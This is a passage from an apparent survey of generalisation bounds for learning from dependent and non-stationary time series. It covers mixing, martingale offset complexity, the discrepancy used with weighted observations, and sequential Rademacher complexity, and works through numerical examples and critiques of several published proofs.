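Roy, Balasubramanian and Erdogdu (2021), in *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data*, extend the small-ball method to closed convex classes and exponentially $\beta$-mixing series. They make an assumption about the product $e_th(X_t)$. If its tails fall exponentially, in the sub-Weibull sense, their bound on $\|h\|^2$ for the ERM is of order $T^{-1/2+\epsilon}$ for any small $\epsilon>0$, or the complexity of the class if that is larger. If the tails fall only like $x^{-q}$ with $q>2$, the rate is

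$$T^{-\frac12\left(1-\frac1q\right)+\epsilon},$$

which is close to $T^{-1/4}$ for $q$ near 2.

These rates are slow because the tail condition does not become stricter as $h$ shrinks, so the noise part lacks the factor $\|h\|$ that localisation needs. Roy and colleagues obtain the rate $T^{-1+\epsilon}$ for exponential tails when the eighth moment of every $h$ is comparable to the fourth power of its second moment.

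Their proof seems to have a gap, because it applies a tail bound for one fixed $h$ to the ERM, which depends on the data. The result therefore has no term for how well a rich class can fit noise. If the data are independent and Gaussian and the number of coefficients grows like $\sqrt T$, least squares has an excess risk of order $1/\sqrt T$, but the complexity term in their bound vanishes and leaves $T^{-1+\epsilon}$. The stated rate is still right for a fixed number of coefficients, since $T^{\epsilon}$ eventually exceeds any constant, but the paper's examples are about high-dimensional regression.

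One of them compares the squared loss with the Huber loss when the inputs are Gaussian and the noise has polynomial tails. The bound on $\|h\|^2$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$ for the squared loss and $T^{-1+\epsilon}$ for the Huber loss. But these are both upper bounds, and for a fixed number of coefficients Brownlees and Guðmundsson obtain $\log T/T$ for the squared loss with equally heavy tails. The better argument for the Huber loss is that its bound fails with probability exponentially small in a power of $T$, whereas the failure probability of Brownlees and Guðmundsson's bound falls like $1/\log T$.

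### Does dependence have to shrink the sample?

We can fit two classes to the same 10,000 observations of the autoregression. If the class consists of constants, the ERM is the sample mean, and its excess risk is the square of that mean. This averages 0.01, the same as with 526 independent observations. If the class consists of the predictors $\theta x$, the excess risk averages about 0.0001, the same as with 10,000 independent observations.

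The difference comes from the noise part, whose variance contains the covariances between $e_sh(X_s)$ and $e_th(X_t)$ for $s\neq t$. For the predictors $\theta x$, the error $e_t=W_t$ has mean zero given everything up to the time of the forecast, so these covariances are zero for every $h$, however strongly the inputs depend on one another. For the constants, the error is $U_t$, whose correlation at lag $l$ is $0.9^{l}$.

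Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, prove that in the worst case no method can avoid this cost. They study linear regression with $p$ inputs from a Markov chain. The mixing time $\tau$ is the number of steps after which the chain is within total variation distance 1/4 of its stationary distribution from any start. If the linear model may be wrong and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, then for every method there is a chain with mixing time at most $\tau$ on which the expected excess risk is at least

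$$c\,\frac{\tau\sigma^2p}{T},$$

once $T$ exceeds a multiple of $p^2\tau\sigma^2$. The proof constructs two chains that with high probability produce identical data up to time $T$ but have different best coefficients. A crude method that keeps about one observation in every $\tau$ and discards the rest attains this rate up to logarithms.

If the linear model is right and the noise is independent of the inputs, the best possible rate is $\sigma^2p/T$, without $\tau$. The mixing time then enters only through a term of order

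$$\Bigl(1-\frac{C}{\tau\kappa}\Bigr)^{T},$$

where $1/\kappa$ is a lower limit on the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E\,XX'$. This term is present even without noise, because nobody can learn a coefficient from inputs that have not yet occurred. Suppose that the input is either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, that the chain starts at $(1,0)$, and that it moves to $(0,1)$ with probability $1/(\tau\kappa)$ per step. With $\tau=100$ and $\kappa=10$, there is a 37% chance that the forecaster has not seen $(0,1)$ after 1,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, the chance is 0.005%. A term that disappears this fast imposes a burn-in but does not change the rate.

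Even with a correct model, some algorithms do not achieve the better rate. Bresler and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each observation, has a rate worse by a factor of $\tau$ if its step size is constant, even when it averages its later iterates. If the model is wrong, it can remain a fixed distance from the best coefficients. Running several instances of the algorithm in parallel restores the rate $\sigma^2p/T$ for a correct model. For Gaussian autoregressive inputs, replaying stored observations reduces the factor from $\tau$ to $\sqrt\tau$.

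### Noise that the past cannot predict

Ziemann and Tu (2022), in *Learning with little mixing*, extend the favourable case to nonlinear classes and to the ERM itself. Their model is

$$Y_t=f^*(X_t)+W_t,$$

where $f^*$ belongs to the class and $W_t$ has mean zero given the current inputs and the whole past. This is a strong form of realisability. If a forecaster uses two lags and a third lag also helps, the errors are partly predictable and the assumption fails.

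The functions $h=f-f^*$ must also satisfy a moment condition called hypercontractivity. For stationary data, it requires constants $C$ and $a$, with $a$ between 1 and 2, such that

$$\mathbb E\,h(X)^4\le C\,\bigl(\mathbb E\,h(X)^2\bigr)^{a}.$$

Linear functions of Gaussian inputs satisfy the condition with $a=2$ and $C=3$. If all functions are bounded by $B$, the condition holds with $a=1$ and $C=B^2$. No larger $a$ works for functions that equal 1 on a rare event and 0 elsewhere. Like the small-ball assumption, the condition with $a=2$ excludes differences concentrated on rare inputs.

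The measure of dependence is a $T\times T$ matrix $\Gamma$, called the dependency matrix and due to Paul-Marie Samson. It has ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. For a stationary Markov chain, the entry $l$ places to the right of the diagonal is $\sqrt{2\phi(l)}$. The operator norm $\|\Gamma\|$ is the largest factor by which $\Gamma$ can stretch a vector, and it equals 1 for independent inputs. For the label that switches sign with probability 0.05, $\phi(l)=0.9^{l}/2$ and $\|\Gamma\|^2$ approaches 380 as $T$ grows.

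Suppose that the functions $h$ are bounded by $B$ and that the class contains $sh$ whenever it contains $h$ and $0\le s\le1$. Theorem 4.1 of the paper then states that, for any $r$ between 0 and $B$, the ERM satisfies

$$\mathbb E\|\hat f-f^*\|^2\le8\,\mathbb E\,\sup_h\frac1T\sum_{t}\bigl(4W_th(X_t)-h(X_t)^2\bigr)+r^2+B^2N_r\exp\Bigl(-\frac{T\,r^{4-2a}}{8C\|\Gamma\|^2}\Bigr).$$

The supremum, called the martingale offset complexity, measures how well the class can fit the noise. It subtracts $h(X_t)^2$, so a function far from zero affects the supremum only if it fits the noise very well. This makes the localisation automatic. For a linear class with $p$ coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the supremum is about $4p\sigma^2/T$ on average, which contributes $32p\sigma^2/T$ to the bound. In the autoregression with 10,000 observations, this contribution is 0.0032, or 32 times the actual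 excess risk. For general classes, chaining bounds the supremum by the same expression as for independent inputs.

We can choose the tolerance $r^2$ to be smaller than the noise term. The exponential term bounds the contribution from samples in which the quadratic part is too small for some function at distance $r$ or more. For a single function, this happens with probability at most the exponential, and $N_r$ is the number of functions in a fine net at distance exactly $r$. It is enough to check functions at that distance because every function further away can be scaled down to one at distance $r$.

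Only the exponential term contains $\Gamma$, so dependence affects the burn-in and not the rate. The burn-in can still be long. With $a=2$, $C=3$, $B=1$, $\|\Gamma\|^2=380$ and a net of $10^{13}$ functions, roughly the size needed for ten coefficients, the exponential term falls below $1/T$ only at about 390,000 observations. If $a=1$, the exponent contains $Tr^2/\|\Gamma\|^2$, so $r^2$ must be at least of order $\|\Gamma\|^2/T$, and dependence affects the rate as well.

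For classes with finitely many parameters and $a=2$, the theorem requires only that $\|\Gamma\|^2$ grow more slowly than $T$. For Markov chains, Ziemann and Tu translate this into a condition that would allow $\phi(l)$ to decay like any negative power of $l$. That condition seems too weak, because the entries of $\Gamma$ are square roots. If $\phi(l)=l^{-s}$ with $s<2$, the row sums are of order $T^{1-s/2}$ and $\|\Gamma\|^2$ is of order $T^{2-s}$, so $s$ has to exceed 1. This is still a much weaker requirement than geometric mixing. For a larger class with $\log N(\varepsilon)$ of order $1/\varepsilon$, the rate is $T^{-2/3}$, again as for independent data, and the corrected requirement is $s>4/3$.

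The Gaussian autoregression has $\phi(l)=1$ at every lag, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Ziemann and Tu truncate the noise at a level it is unlikely to exceed anywhere on the path, so the truncated series equals the original with high probability. The truncated series is also bounded, which makes its dependency matrix manageable.

### A test on a one-layer nonlinear system

The main application in the paper is a system in which the next state is a nonlinear function of the current one,

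$$X_{t+1}=\sigma(AX_t)+\text{noise},$$

where $\sigma$ acts on each of the $d$ coordinates separately and the matrix $A$ is unknown. Each coordinate is the output of a single unit, so this is simpler than a network with a hidden layer. The function $\sigma$ must have slope at most 1 and at least some $\zeta>0$. This admits the leaky ReLU, which has a positive slope on both sides of zero, but not the ordinary ReLU or tanh. With noise of variance $\sigma_W^2$ in every coordinate, the excess risk after the burn-in is at most of order $\sigma_W^2d^2/T$, up to logarithms. This is nearly the best possible rate for $d^2$ parameters.

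Ziemann and Tu simulated the system with $d=25$, which gives 625 parameters, a leaky ReLU with slope 0.5 for negative inputs, and noise variance 0.01. The matrix $A$ had random singular vectors. Twelve of its singular values were $\rho$ and the other thirteen were $\rho/3$, with $\rho=0.9$ in one set of runs and 0.99 in another. They compared the ERM from a single path with an ERM from independent pairs. To generate the $t$-th pair, they started a new path and ran it for $t$ steps. Every fixed predictor has the same risk in both designs, so any difference between the two ERMs is due to dependence. They repeated the comparison on 20 training sets and measured the excess risk on 1,000 new paths.

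As $T$ grew, the excess risk from the single path approached that from the independent pairs, and for $\rho=0.99$ it took longer. Both trends agree with the theory, but its burn-in is far too pessimistic. The sufficient sample size grows like

$$\frac{d^4}{\zeta^4(1-\rho^2)^6}$$

in this design, before constants and logarithms. That is about $10^{11}$ observations for $\rho=0.9$ and $10^{17}$ for $\rho=0.99$. Ziemann and Tu themselves consider the power of $d$ improvable. The simulation also gives the ERM the correct class by construction, so it does not test the case in which Bresler and colleagues show that dependence must be costly.

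Later work covers other kinds of system. *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) considers systems whose next state is a linear combination, with unknown coefficients, of known nonlinear functions of the current state and input. If the inputs are independent and random and the functions are bounded and real-analytic, the least squares estimate of the coefficients converges at rate $1/\sqrt T$, as in linear systems. *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory* (2026) combines a critical radius with a martingale offset bound for systems that switch between several nonlinear rules.

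### When the model is wrong

If the errors are predictable, we can no longer use the fact that their covariances vanish. Ziemann and colleagues return to blocking and replace Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's. Suppose that blocks of length $M$ are independent of one another and that the errors and the function $h$ are bounded by $B_e$ and $B_h$. Then the centred average of $e_th(X_t)$ exceeds

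$$2\|h\|\sqrt{\frac{Vx}{T}}+\frac{4M\,B_eB_h\,x}{T}$$

with probability at most $2e^{-x}$. Here $V$ is the variance of $M^{-1/2}\sum_{t=1}^{M}e_th(X_t)/\|h\|$, so it includes the correlations within a block. The block length multiplies only the term of order $1/T$. If the data are in fact independent, cutting them into blocks of 85 leaves the leading term unchanged, whereas it makes the bound from Hoeffding's inequality $\sqrt{85}\approx9$ times larger.

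For a whole class with $p$ parameters, $x$ has to be of order $p$. At the critical radius, $\|h\|$ is of order $\sqrt{p/T}$, so the leading term is of order $p/T$ and the other is of order $MB_hp/T$. If $B_h$ stays the same as $\|h\|$ shrinks, the block length is back in the rate. Ziemann and colleagues therefore assume, in the bounded case, that

$$\sup_x|h(x)|\le L\,\|h\|^{\eta}$$

for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1. They call such classes weakly sub-Gaussian and also have a version for unbounded functions. Under this condition the term with $M$ becomes negligible near the best predictor once $T$ is large enough.

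The number of observations needed for the term with $M$ to fall below the leading term depends strongly on $\eta$. With $V=B_e=L=1$, $M=85$ and $p=10$, it is about 290,000 for $\eta=1$ and more than eight billion for $\eta=1/2$. Functions of $d$ inputs with bounded derivatives up to order $s$ have $\eta=2s/(2s+d)$, if the inputs have a density bounded above and away from zero on a suitable bounded region. With ten inputs, $\eta=1/2$ requires bounded derivatives up to order five.

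After the burn-in, the ERM satisfies

$$\|\hat f-f_{\theta_0}\|^2\le c\,V\,\frac{p+\log(1/\delta)}{T}$$

with probability at least $1-4\delta$, where $V$ is now the largest such variance over functions near the best predictor, or a slightly higher moment if the functions are unbounded. In the autoregression, $V$ is about 100 for the class of constants and 1 for the predictors $\theta x$. Dividing by 10,000 gives 0.01 and 0.0001, the two excess risks found above. The result is therefore compatible with the lower bound of Bresler and colleagues, because with a wrong model $V$ can be as large as a multiple of $\tau\sigma^2$.

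*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) controls the fluctuations near the best predictor with the $\rho$-mixing coefficient $\rho(l)$, which is the largest possible correlation between a function of the past and a function of the future $l$ steps later. For a stationary series, $V$ is at most the variance for independent data times $1+2\sum_l\rho(l)$. The paper still uses $\beta$-mixing for the coupling.

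### What this leaves for networks of fixed width

The theorem of Ziemann and colleagues requires the class to be convex or the problem to be realisable. This restriction is needed even when the data are independent. Suppose a class contains only the constants $1$ and $-1$, and the target has variance 1 and mean $1/\sqrt T$. With independent data, the ERM picks $-1$ whenever the sample mean is negative, which happens about 16% of the time. This mistake raises the risk by $4/\sqrt T$, so the expected excess risk is about $0.63/\sqrt T$. If the class contained all constants between $-1$ and $1$, the ERM would be close to the sample mean and its excess risk would be about $1/T$.

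Networks with $K$ hidden units do not form a convex class. The average of $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$ is $|x|/2$, which needs two ReLU units although each function needs only one. Averaging two networks can double the width. The class becomes convex if we allow any width and bound the sum of the absolute output weights, but it can then no longer be described by finitely many parameters, and the rate $p/T$ no longer holds.

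The remaining condition is realisability, which here means that some network with $K$ units equals the regression function. Ziemann and colleagues assume only $\mathbb E[e_t\mid X_t]=0$, which allows errors that are predictable from older values. The 2022 theorem rules out such errors. On bounded inputs with a suitable density, tanh networks with bounded weights have bounded derivatives of every order, so they are weakly sub-Gaussian with $\eta$ as close to 1 as we like, though $L$ may grow as $\eta$ approaches 1. The rate is then $V\,K(d+1)/T$, compared with the square root in the corollary of Amorino and colleagues. ReLU networks have only one bounded derivative, so with ten inputs $\eta=1/6$ and the burn-in grows like the twelfth power of the block length.

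The same property connects the two theorems. Since $h^4\le(\sup|h|)^2h^2$, a weakly sub-Gaussian class satisfies

$$\mathbb E\,h(X)^4\le L^2\bigl(\mathbb E\,h(X)^2\bigr)^{1+\eta},$$

which is hypercontractivity with $a=1+\eta$. The theorem of Ziemann and Tu therefore also gives a fast rate for these networks, provided that the noise is unpredictable and the dependency matrix grows slowly enough.

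Ziemann and colleagues give another way to establish the condition for classes that are smooth in their parameters. They assume that the distance from $\theta$ to the nearest best parameter is at most a constant times $\|f_\theta-f_{\theta_0}\|^{\eta}$. Such inequalities hold for many smooth functions, but the exponent is usually unknown, and it can be small when the network has more units than it needs. If the true function is 0 and the network is $\psi\tanh(wx)$, the fit is perfect whenever $\psi=0$ or $w=0$. The distance to the nearest perfect fit can be as large as $\sqrt{|\psi w|}$, so this approach gives only $\eta=1/2$. Their proposition also covers only differences between a predictor and the best one. The theorem needs the condition for differences between any two predictors, so networks would need an additional argument.

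When no network of width $K$ is exact, Ziemann and colleagues suggest replacing the ERM with the star estimator, which Jean-Yves Audibert introduced in 2007. It finds the ERM $\hat f$ and then minimises the empirical risk again over all mixtures $(1-s)\hat f+sf$, where $f$ is in the class and $0\le s\le1$. With the two constants above, the second step can choose any value between $-1$ and $1$, which removes the problem. For networks, the resulting network has up to $2K$ units, and the guarantee compares its risk with that of the best network of width $K$. The forecaster must solve two global minimisation problems instead of one.

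### Many independent series

Some datasets consist of $m$ independent series of length $T$, such as recordings from different patients. Treating each series as one observation gives an effective sample size of $m$. If each series mixes, joining the series and using blocking gives about $mT$ divided by the mixing time. *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) obtains the full $mT$ in a range of models without assuming that the series mix.

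They study maximum likelihood estimation in a correctly specified model with $p$ parameters. With Gaussian noise of known variance, this is the same as least squares. The argument begins by treating each series as one observation, which bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true distributions of a whole series by roughly $p/m$. The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of two densities. Near the true parameter $\theta^*$, its square is approximately

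$$\tfrac14(\theta-\theta^*)'\,\mathcal I\,(\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the Fisher information matrix of a series of length $T$. If every direction of $\mathcal I$ grows in proportion to $T$, the squared parameter error is of order $p/(mT)$. With ten parameters and 100 series of length 100, this replaces 0.1 with 0.001.

The growth of $\mathcal I$ is essential. If each series repeats the result of one toss of a possibly unfair coin, the effective sample size remains $m$ however long the series are. An unstable linear system never mixes but can still be very informative. For linear systems with $d$ coordinates, earlier work cited by Shekhtman and colleagues proves the rate $d^2/(mT)$ without assuming stability when $m$ is at least a constant multiple of $d$.

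The paper's examples include mixtures of two-state Markov chains, regression with non-Gaussian noise, systems with a sinusoidal activation, and a simplified attention model for sequences. In all of them, the rates nearly match those of asymptotic theory. The framework assumes that only one parameter value produces the true distribution. Networks with a hidden layer violate this assumption, so one would first have to restrict the parameter set, for example by fixing the order of the units.

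## Bounds for series that are not stationary or not mixing

The coin autoregression $V_t=\tfrac12(V_{t-1}+C_t)$ is not mixing, but the influence of its starting value halves at every step. When the influence of the past fades in this way, a generalisation bound can assume smooth predictors and a smooth loss instead of mixing.

### Forgetting without mixing

Diop and Kengne (2022), in *Statistical learning for ψ-weakly dependent processes*, prove a uniform bound under psi-weak dependence, which limits only the covariances between smooth functions of the past and the future. The predictors must share a Lipschitz constant, and the loss must be Lipschitz and bounded. When the dependence coefficients decay exponentially, their inequality for a single predictor is

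$$\mathbb P\bigl(R(\theta)-R_T(\theta)>\varepsilon\bigr)\le\exp\left(-\frac{T^2\varepsilon^2}{2A+2C\,(T\varepsilon)^{5/3}}\right).$$

Here $A$ is any upper bound on the variance of the sum of the $T$ losses, and $C$ depends on the largest loss, the speed of decay and $A/T$. A union bound over a finite cover extends the inequality to the whole class.

These assumptions cover the coin autoregression, with the pairs $(V_{t-1},V_t)$ as observations, but the constants are large. For the mean of 10,000 values, the best choice of $A$ gives an error of at most about 0.22 with 95% confidence. Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.022, but it is too weak for a union bound over a large class.

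For predictors of smoothness $\nu$ in $d$ inputs, Diop and Kengne derive an excess risk of order $T^{-\nu/(6(\nu+d))}$, which is never better than $T^{-1/6}$. The rate is this slow largely because their derivation replaces the $\varepsilon$ in the denominator by its largest possible value. If we keep $\varepsilon$, the rate improves to $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+2d)}$ whenever $\nu\ge4d$. With one input and $\nu=4$, for example, it improves from about $T^{-0.13}$ to $T^{-0.40}$.

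They also state this faster rate for coefficients that decay only like $l^{-\gamma}$ with $\gamma>3$, provided that $T$ is large. The theorem behind that result cannot be right as stated. Suppose a series draws a label $\pm1$ with equal probability, keeps it for a random time that exceeds $l$ with probability of order $l^{-5}$, and then draws a new label and a new time. Its dependence coefficients fall roughly like $l^{-4}$. With probability of order $T^{-4}$, the label stays the same throughout the sample, and the empirical risk of a constant classifier then differs from its true risk by 1/2. The theorem implies that the probability of such an error is exponentially small in $T$.

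In their simulations, the excess risk of linear predictors shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows from 100 to 2,000. The noise is uniformly distributed, so at least the series simulated from the linear model is also $\beta$-mixing and does not test the new assumption. *Deep learning for ψ-weakly dependent processes* (Kengne and Wade, 2023) extends the approach to deep networks and reports a rate of $T^{-1/a}$ for every $a>2$.

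### Contraction

*Rademacher learning rates for iterated random functions* replaces the mixing assumption with contraction. Each observation is $Z_t=F(Z_{t-1},\vartheta_t)$ with independent noise $\vartheta_t$. When two states are updated with the same noise, the expected distance between them after one step is at most $\rho<1$ times the distance before it. Distances between states are at most 1, and the loss is bounded by $L$ and differs between two states by at most $L$ times their distance.

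For the coin autoregression, the state has to be the pair $(x,y)=(V_{t-1},V_t)$, which moves to $(y,(y+C_{t+1})/2)$. With equal weights on the two coordinates, the distance between two pairs can grow. If the older value has weight 1/4 and the newer value has weight 1, the new distance is at most $\tfrac14+\tfrac12=\tfrac34$ of the old one, so $\rho=3/4$.

Contraction limits how much a single observation can influence the largest gap between risk and empirical risk. Changing the state at one time changes the later states by $\rho$, $\rho^2$ and so on, so the effect on the gap is at most $L/((1-\rho)T)$. A martingale argument then shows that the gap exceeds its mean by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

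$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2(1-\rho)^2T}{L^2}\right).$$

The paper bounds the mean gap by the Rademacher complexity of the dependent observations, using a symmetrisation argument that requires independent data. Suppose each label keeps the previous label's value with probability 0.99 and is otherwise set by a new fair coin toss, which gives $\rho=0.99$. For the two constant classifiers and 10,000 observations, the mean gap is 0.056, but the claimed bound is 0.008. The main theorem is therefore not proved as stated.

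The close copies used earlier for the coin autoregression repair the argument. If we restart the series $M$ steps before each observation, the copy differs from its original by at most $\rho^M$ on average. With $n=T/M$, the mean of the largest gap is at most

$$\mathfrak R_n+L\rho^M,$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the complexity of $n$ independent draws. For the coin autoregression, a spacing of 14 makes the copies agree to within 0.0001, so 10,000 observations count as about 714 in the complexity term.

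### Regression under $\tau$-mixing

*Beyond the Independence Assumption* (Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies deep Q-learning, which repeatedly fits a network to small batches from a stored trajectory. The paper treats each fit as a regression with exponentially $\tau$-mixing inputs. If a batch preserves the order of the trajectory and contains no repeats, two observations $l$ places apart in the batch were at least $l$ steps apart in the trajectory, so dependence, as measured by $\tau$, decays at least as fast in the batch as in the trajectory. The usual method, sampling with replacement, does not have this property.

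For a regression function of smoothness $\nu$ and $T$ observations in the batch, the squared distance between the fitted network and the regression function is of order

$$\left(\frac{(\log T)^3}{T}\right)^{\frac{\nu}{\nu+d}} .$$

The exponent for independent data is $2\nu/(2\nu+d)$. With $\nu=2$ and four inputs ($d=4$), the exponent falls from 1/2 for independent data to 1/3. If the regression function has a lower-dimensional structure, a smaller number can replace $d$.

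The rate of Halgryn and colleagues is slower than the rate for independent data, with a different exponent, because their estimation error contains the square of the logarithm of the covering number instead of the first power. They attribute the slower rate to a smaller effective sample size, but that size is of order $T/\log T$, which can account only for a logarithmic factor. The deep-network rates under exponential $\mathcal C$-mixing, which is also defined with smooth test functions, keep the exponent for independent data, so the change in exponent may be an artefact of the proof.

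The coin autoregression is exponentially $\tau$-mixing, but the theorem also assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs. Each input $V_{t-1}$ is independent of the coin $C_t$, but the next input $V_t$ has that coin as its first binary digit. If the noise must be independent of the whole series of inputs, the theorem does not cover this autoregression. The same problem arises in Q-learning when a batch contains consecutive steps, because the next state affects both the current noise and the next input.

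Halgryn and colleagues also estimated a proxy for $\tau$ in three standard test environments. Dependence along the trajectories decayed slowly in a pole-balancing task and faster in the other two. Within the batches, it decayed roughly exponentially in all three. The proxy conditions on a short history, so it could miss dependence on the more distant past.

### When the distribution changes

If the distribution drifts, a long record need not say much about the next observation. Kuznetsov and Mohri therefore give the observations weights $q_1,\dots,q_T$, which we can take to be nonnegative with sum 1, and bound the expected loss on the next observation given the past. Write $\ell_t(f)$ for the loss of $f$ at time $t$, and $\mathbb E_{t-1}$ for the expectation given everything before $t$. The discrepancy is

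$$\mathrm{disc}(q)=\sup_f\Bigl(\mathbb E_T\,\ell_{T+1}(f)-\sum_{t=1}^Tq_t\,\mathbb E_{t-1}\,\ell_t(f)\Bigr).$$

It measures how far the next expected loss can lie above the weighted average of the expected losses in the training period. For losses of absolute value at most $B$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_T\,\ell_{T+1}(f)\le\sum_tq_t\,\ell_t(f)+\mathrm{disc}(q)+2\alpha+2B\Bigl(\sum_tq_t^2\Bigr)^{1/2}\sqrt{2\log\frac{\mathcal N(\alpha)}\delta}.$$

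The published bound lacks the factor 2 in front of $B$ because the last optimisation step of the proof drops it. Here $\mathcal N(\alpha)$ is an expected covering number at resolution $\alpha$ for paths that the process could have taken.

The bound requires neither stationarity nor mixing, because the differences $\mathbb E_{t-1}\ell_t(f)-\ell_t(f)$ have mean zero given the past. For a single predictor, their weighted sum satisfies an exponential inequality for any process. The effective sample size is $1/\sum_tq_t^2$, where $q_t$ is the weight on observation $t$. It equals $T$ if all $T$ observations have equal weight, and 100 if only the last 100 are used, with equal weight.

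The bound now works for the coin that is tossed once and recorded for ever. With equal weights, the discrepancy is $1/(2T)$, and a class of two classifiers has a covering number of at most 2. With 10,000 observations, the bound on the next loss of the classifier that matches the label is 0.054 at 95% confidence. Its next loss is actually 0, although its risk on an independent draw is 1/2.

A stationary series can still have a large discrepancy. One example is the Gaussian autoregression with coefficient 0.9 when $U_T=3$, with equal weights and squared loss, ignoring that this loss is unbounded. For constant predictors between $-3$ and 3, the discrepancy is about 19, because the next value has mean 2.7 while the long-run mean is 0. For the predictors $\theta x$ with $|\theta|\le1$, it is about 13.5. This largest difference occurs at the poor predictor $\theta=-1$, although the difference for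 the best predictor, $\theta=0.9$, is zero.

Better weights can remove the discrepancy. Kuznetsov and Mohri consider a Markov chain whose probabilities of moving up or down depend on its current state. If we give weight only to past times when the chain was in the same state as it is now, the discrepancy is zero. With ten equally common states, this weighting uses about 1,000 of 10,000 observations.

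In general, the discrepancy depends on the next expected loss, which is unobserved. Kuznetsov and Mohri show that one can estimate the discrepancy under a mild additional assumption, for example that expected losses are nearly constant over the last $m$ steps and the next one. We can then replace $\mathbb E_T\ell_{T+1}(f)$ by the average loss over those $m$ observations, and the other expected losses by the observed ones. The error from the recent average is at least of order $1/\sqrt m$, so a longer window makes the estimate less noisy but requires expected losses to be stable for longer. No estimate can detect a break that begins at $T+1$. Kuznetsov and Mohri use the estimate to choose the weights and the predictor together.

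### Sequential complexity

To extend the bound from one predictor to a whole class, we need a complexity measure for data that can react to their own past. Alexander Rakhlin, Karthik Sridharan and Ambuj Tewari introduced one in 2010. Ordinary Rademacher complexity fixes the observations and then draws random signs $\xi_t$. In the sequential version, each observation may depend on the earlier signs, so the observations form a binary tree. If $z_t(\xi)$ is the point that the tree assigns after the signs $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_{t-1}$, the sequential Rademacher complexity is

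$$\mathfrak R_T^{\mathrm{seq}}=\sup_{z}\ \mathbb E_\xi\,\sup_f\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\xi_t\,f\bigl(z_t(\xi)\bigr),$$

where the first supremum runs over all trees. The comparisons below use the factor $1/T$ for the ordinary complexity too.

Threshold functions, which equal 1 for $x\ge\theta$ and 0 otherwise, give an example on a tree of depth three. The first point is 1/2. The next point is 1/4 after a plus sign and 3/4 after a minus sign. The third point again halves the remaining interval, so it is 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8. For any signs, some threshold gives 1 at every point with a plus sign and 0 at every point with a minus sign. The sum then equals the number of plus signs, which averages 1.5, and dividing by the depth gives a complexity of 1/2 for this tree. For three fixed, distinct points the ordinary complexity is 1/3.

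The gap widens with $T$, because continuing the binary search gives 1/2 at every depth, while the ordinary complexity is about $0.8/\sqrt T$, or 0.008 for 10,000 observations. The large value reflects a real failure to generalise, which occurs when the input follows this search and each label is a fair coin toss that also decides which half the search continues in. Some threshold then classifies all past labels correctly, but every threshold has an error probability of 1/2 on each label given its past. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, so a finite VC dimension does not guarantee generalisation when the process is unrestricted.

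For linear functions, if the parameter has length at most $A$ and the inputs have length at most 1, the sequential complexity is at most $A/\sqrt T$, the same bound as for the ordinary complexity. The tree does not increase the bound because $\xi_t$ is independent of the point at time $t$ and of everything earlier, so the cross terms in the expected squared length of $\sum_t\xi_tz_t(\xi)$ vanish. The bound does increase for squared losses, since the general inequality that Kuznetsov and Mohri use to pass from linear functions to their squared losses has a factor of about 3,900 at $T=10{,}000$.

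For every process, twice the sequential complexity of the losses bounds the mean of

$$\sup_f\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\bigl(\mathbb E_{t-1}\,\ell_t(f)-\ell_t(f)\bigr).$$

This theory compares the observed losses with the losses expected at each step of the same path. It does not bound the risk on an independent draw, which is why the tangent sequence that *Rademacher complexity of stationary sequences* took from it failed there.

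Taking the supremum of the covering number over all trees can give a bound that is far too loose for a particular process. Kuznetsov and Mohri instead generate a random tree from the process and use its expected covering number. In their example, a chain takes the values 0 and 1, and its next value equals the current one with probability 2/3. The expected covering number of the thresholds is then 2, while the supremum over all trees is at least $2^T$.

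### Slow mixing

If a series mixes slowly, blocking divides the effective sample size by a multiple of the mixing time. Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, tries to avoid this by replacing the average training loss with the largest one. If a path has come close to nearly every point that the process visits, a Lipschitz loss that is small everywhere on the path must be small almost everywhere. Repeated visits to the same region do not weaken the bound, because the argument does not average over them.

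Suppose that the losses lie between 0 and $B$ and have Lipschitz constant $L$, and that the observation space has diameter $D$. Maurer's bound is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ satisfies

$$R(f)\le\max_{t\le T-M}\ell_t(f)+\frac{2L}{T-M}\sum_{k=M+1}^{T}\ \min_{i\le k-M}d(Z_k,Z_i)+B\phi(M)+\frac{eLD\log(1/\delta)}{T-M}.$$

The second term estimates how far a new observation typically lies from the path, and the forecaster can compute it without fitting a predictor. A related bound limits the probability that the loss on a new draw exceeds the largest training loss by more than a chosen amount.

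The last term is too small when $M>1$, because the proof conditions on the whole past up to $k-1$ but treats it as the past up to $k-M$. A counterexample is a two-state chain that keeps its state with probability 0.99 and otherwise redraws it, choosing one of the states with probability only 0.0001. For $T=100{,}000$, $M=2{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the path has probability 0.90 of never visiting this rare state. The indicator of the rare state then has risk 0.0001, but the bound is only 0.000083.

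Applying the proof separately to $M$ interleaved subsequences changes the last term to

$$\frac{eLDM\log(M/\delta)}{T-M}.$$

The spacing now multiplies the term for unusual samples, but it still does not multiply the distance term, which measures complexity. This can make the bound much smaller than a standard one. In Maurer's example, a series moves around a cycle of $N$ states and occasionally jumps to a random one. The class contains all $2^N$ ways of labelling the states. With 1,000 states, a jump probability of 0.001 and ten million observations, a spacing of 7,000 makes $\phi(M)$ about 0.0009. For a predictor with no training errors, a standard bound of order $MN\log2/T$ is then about 0.49, while the repaired bound is about 0.024.

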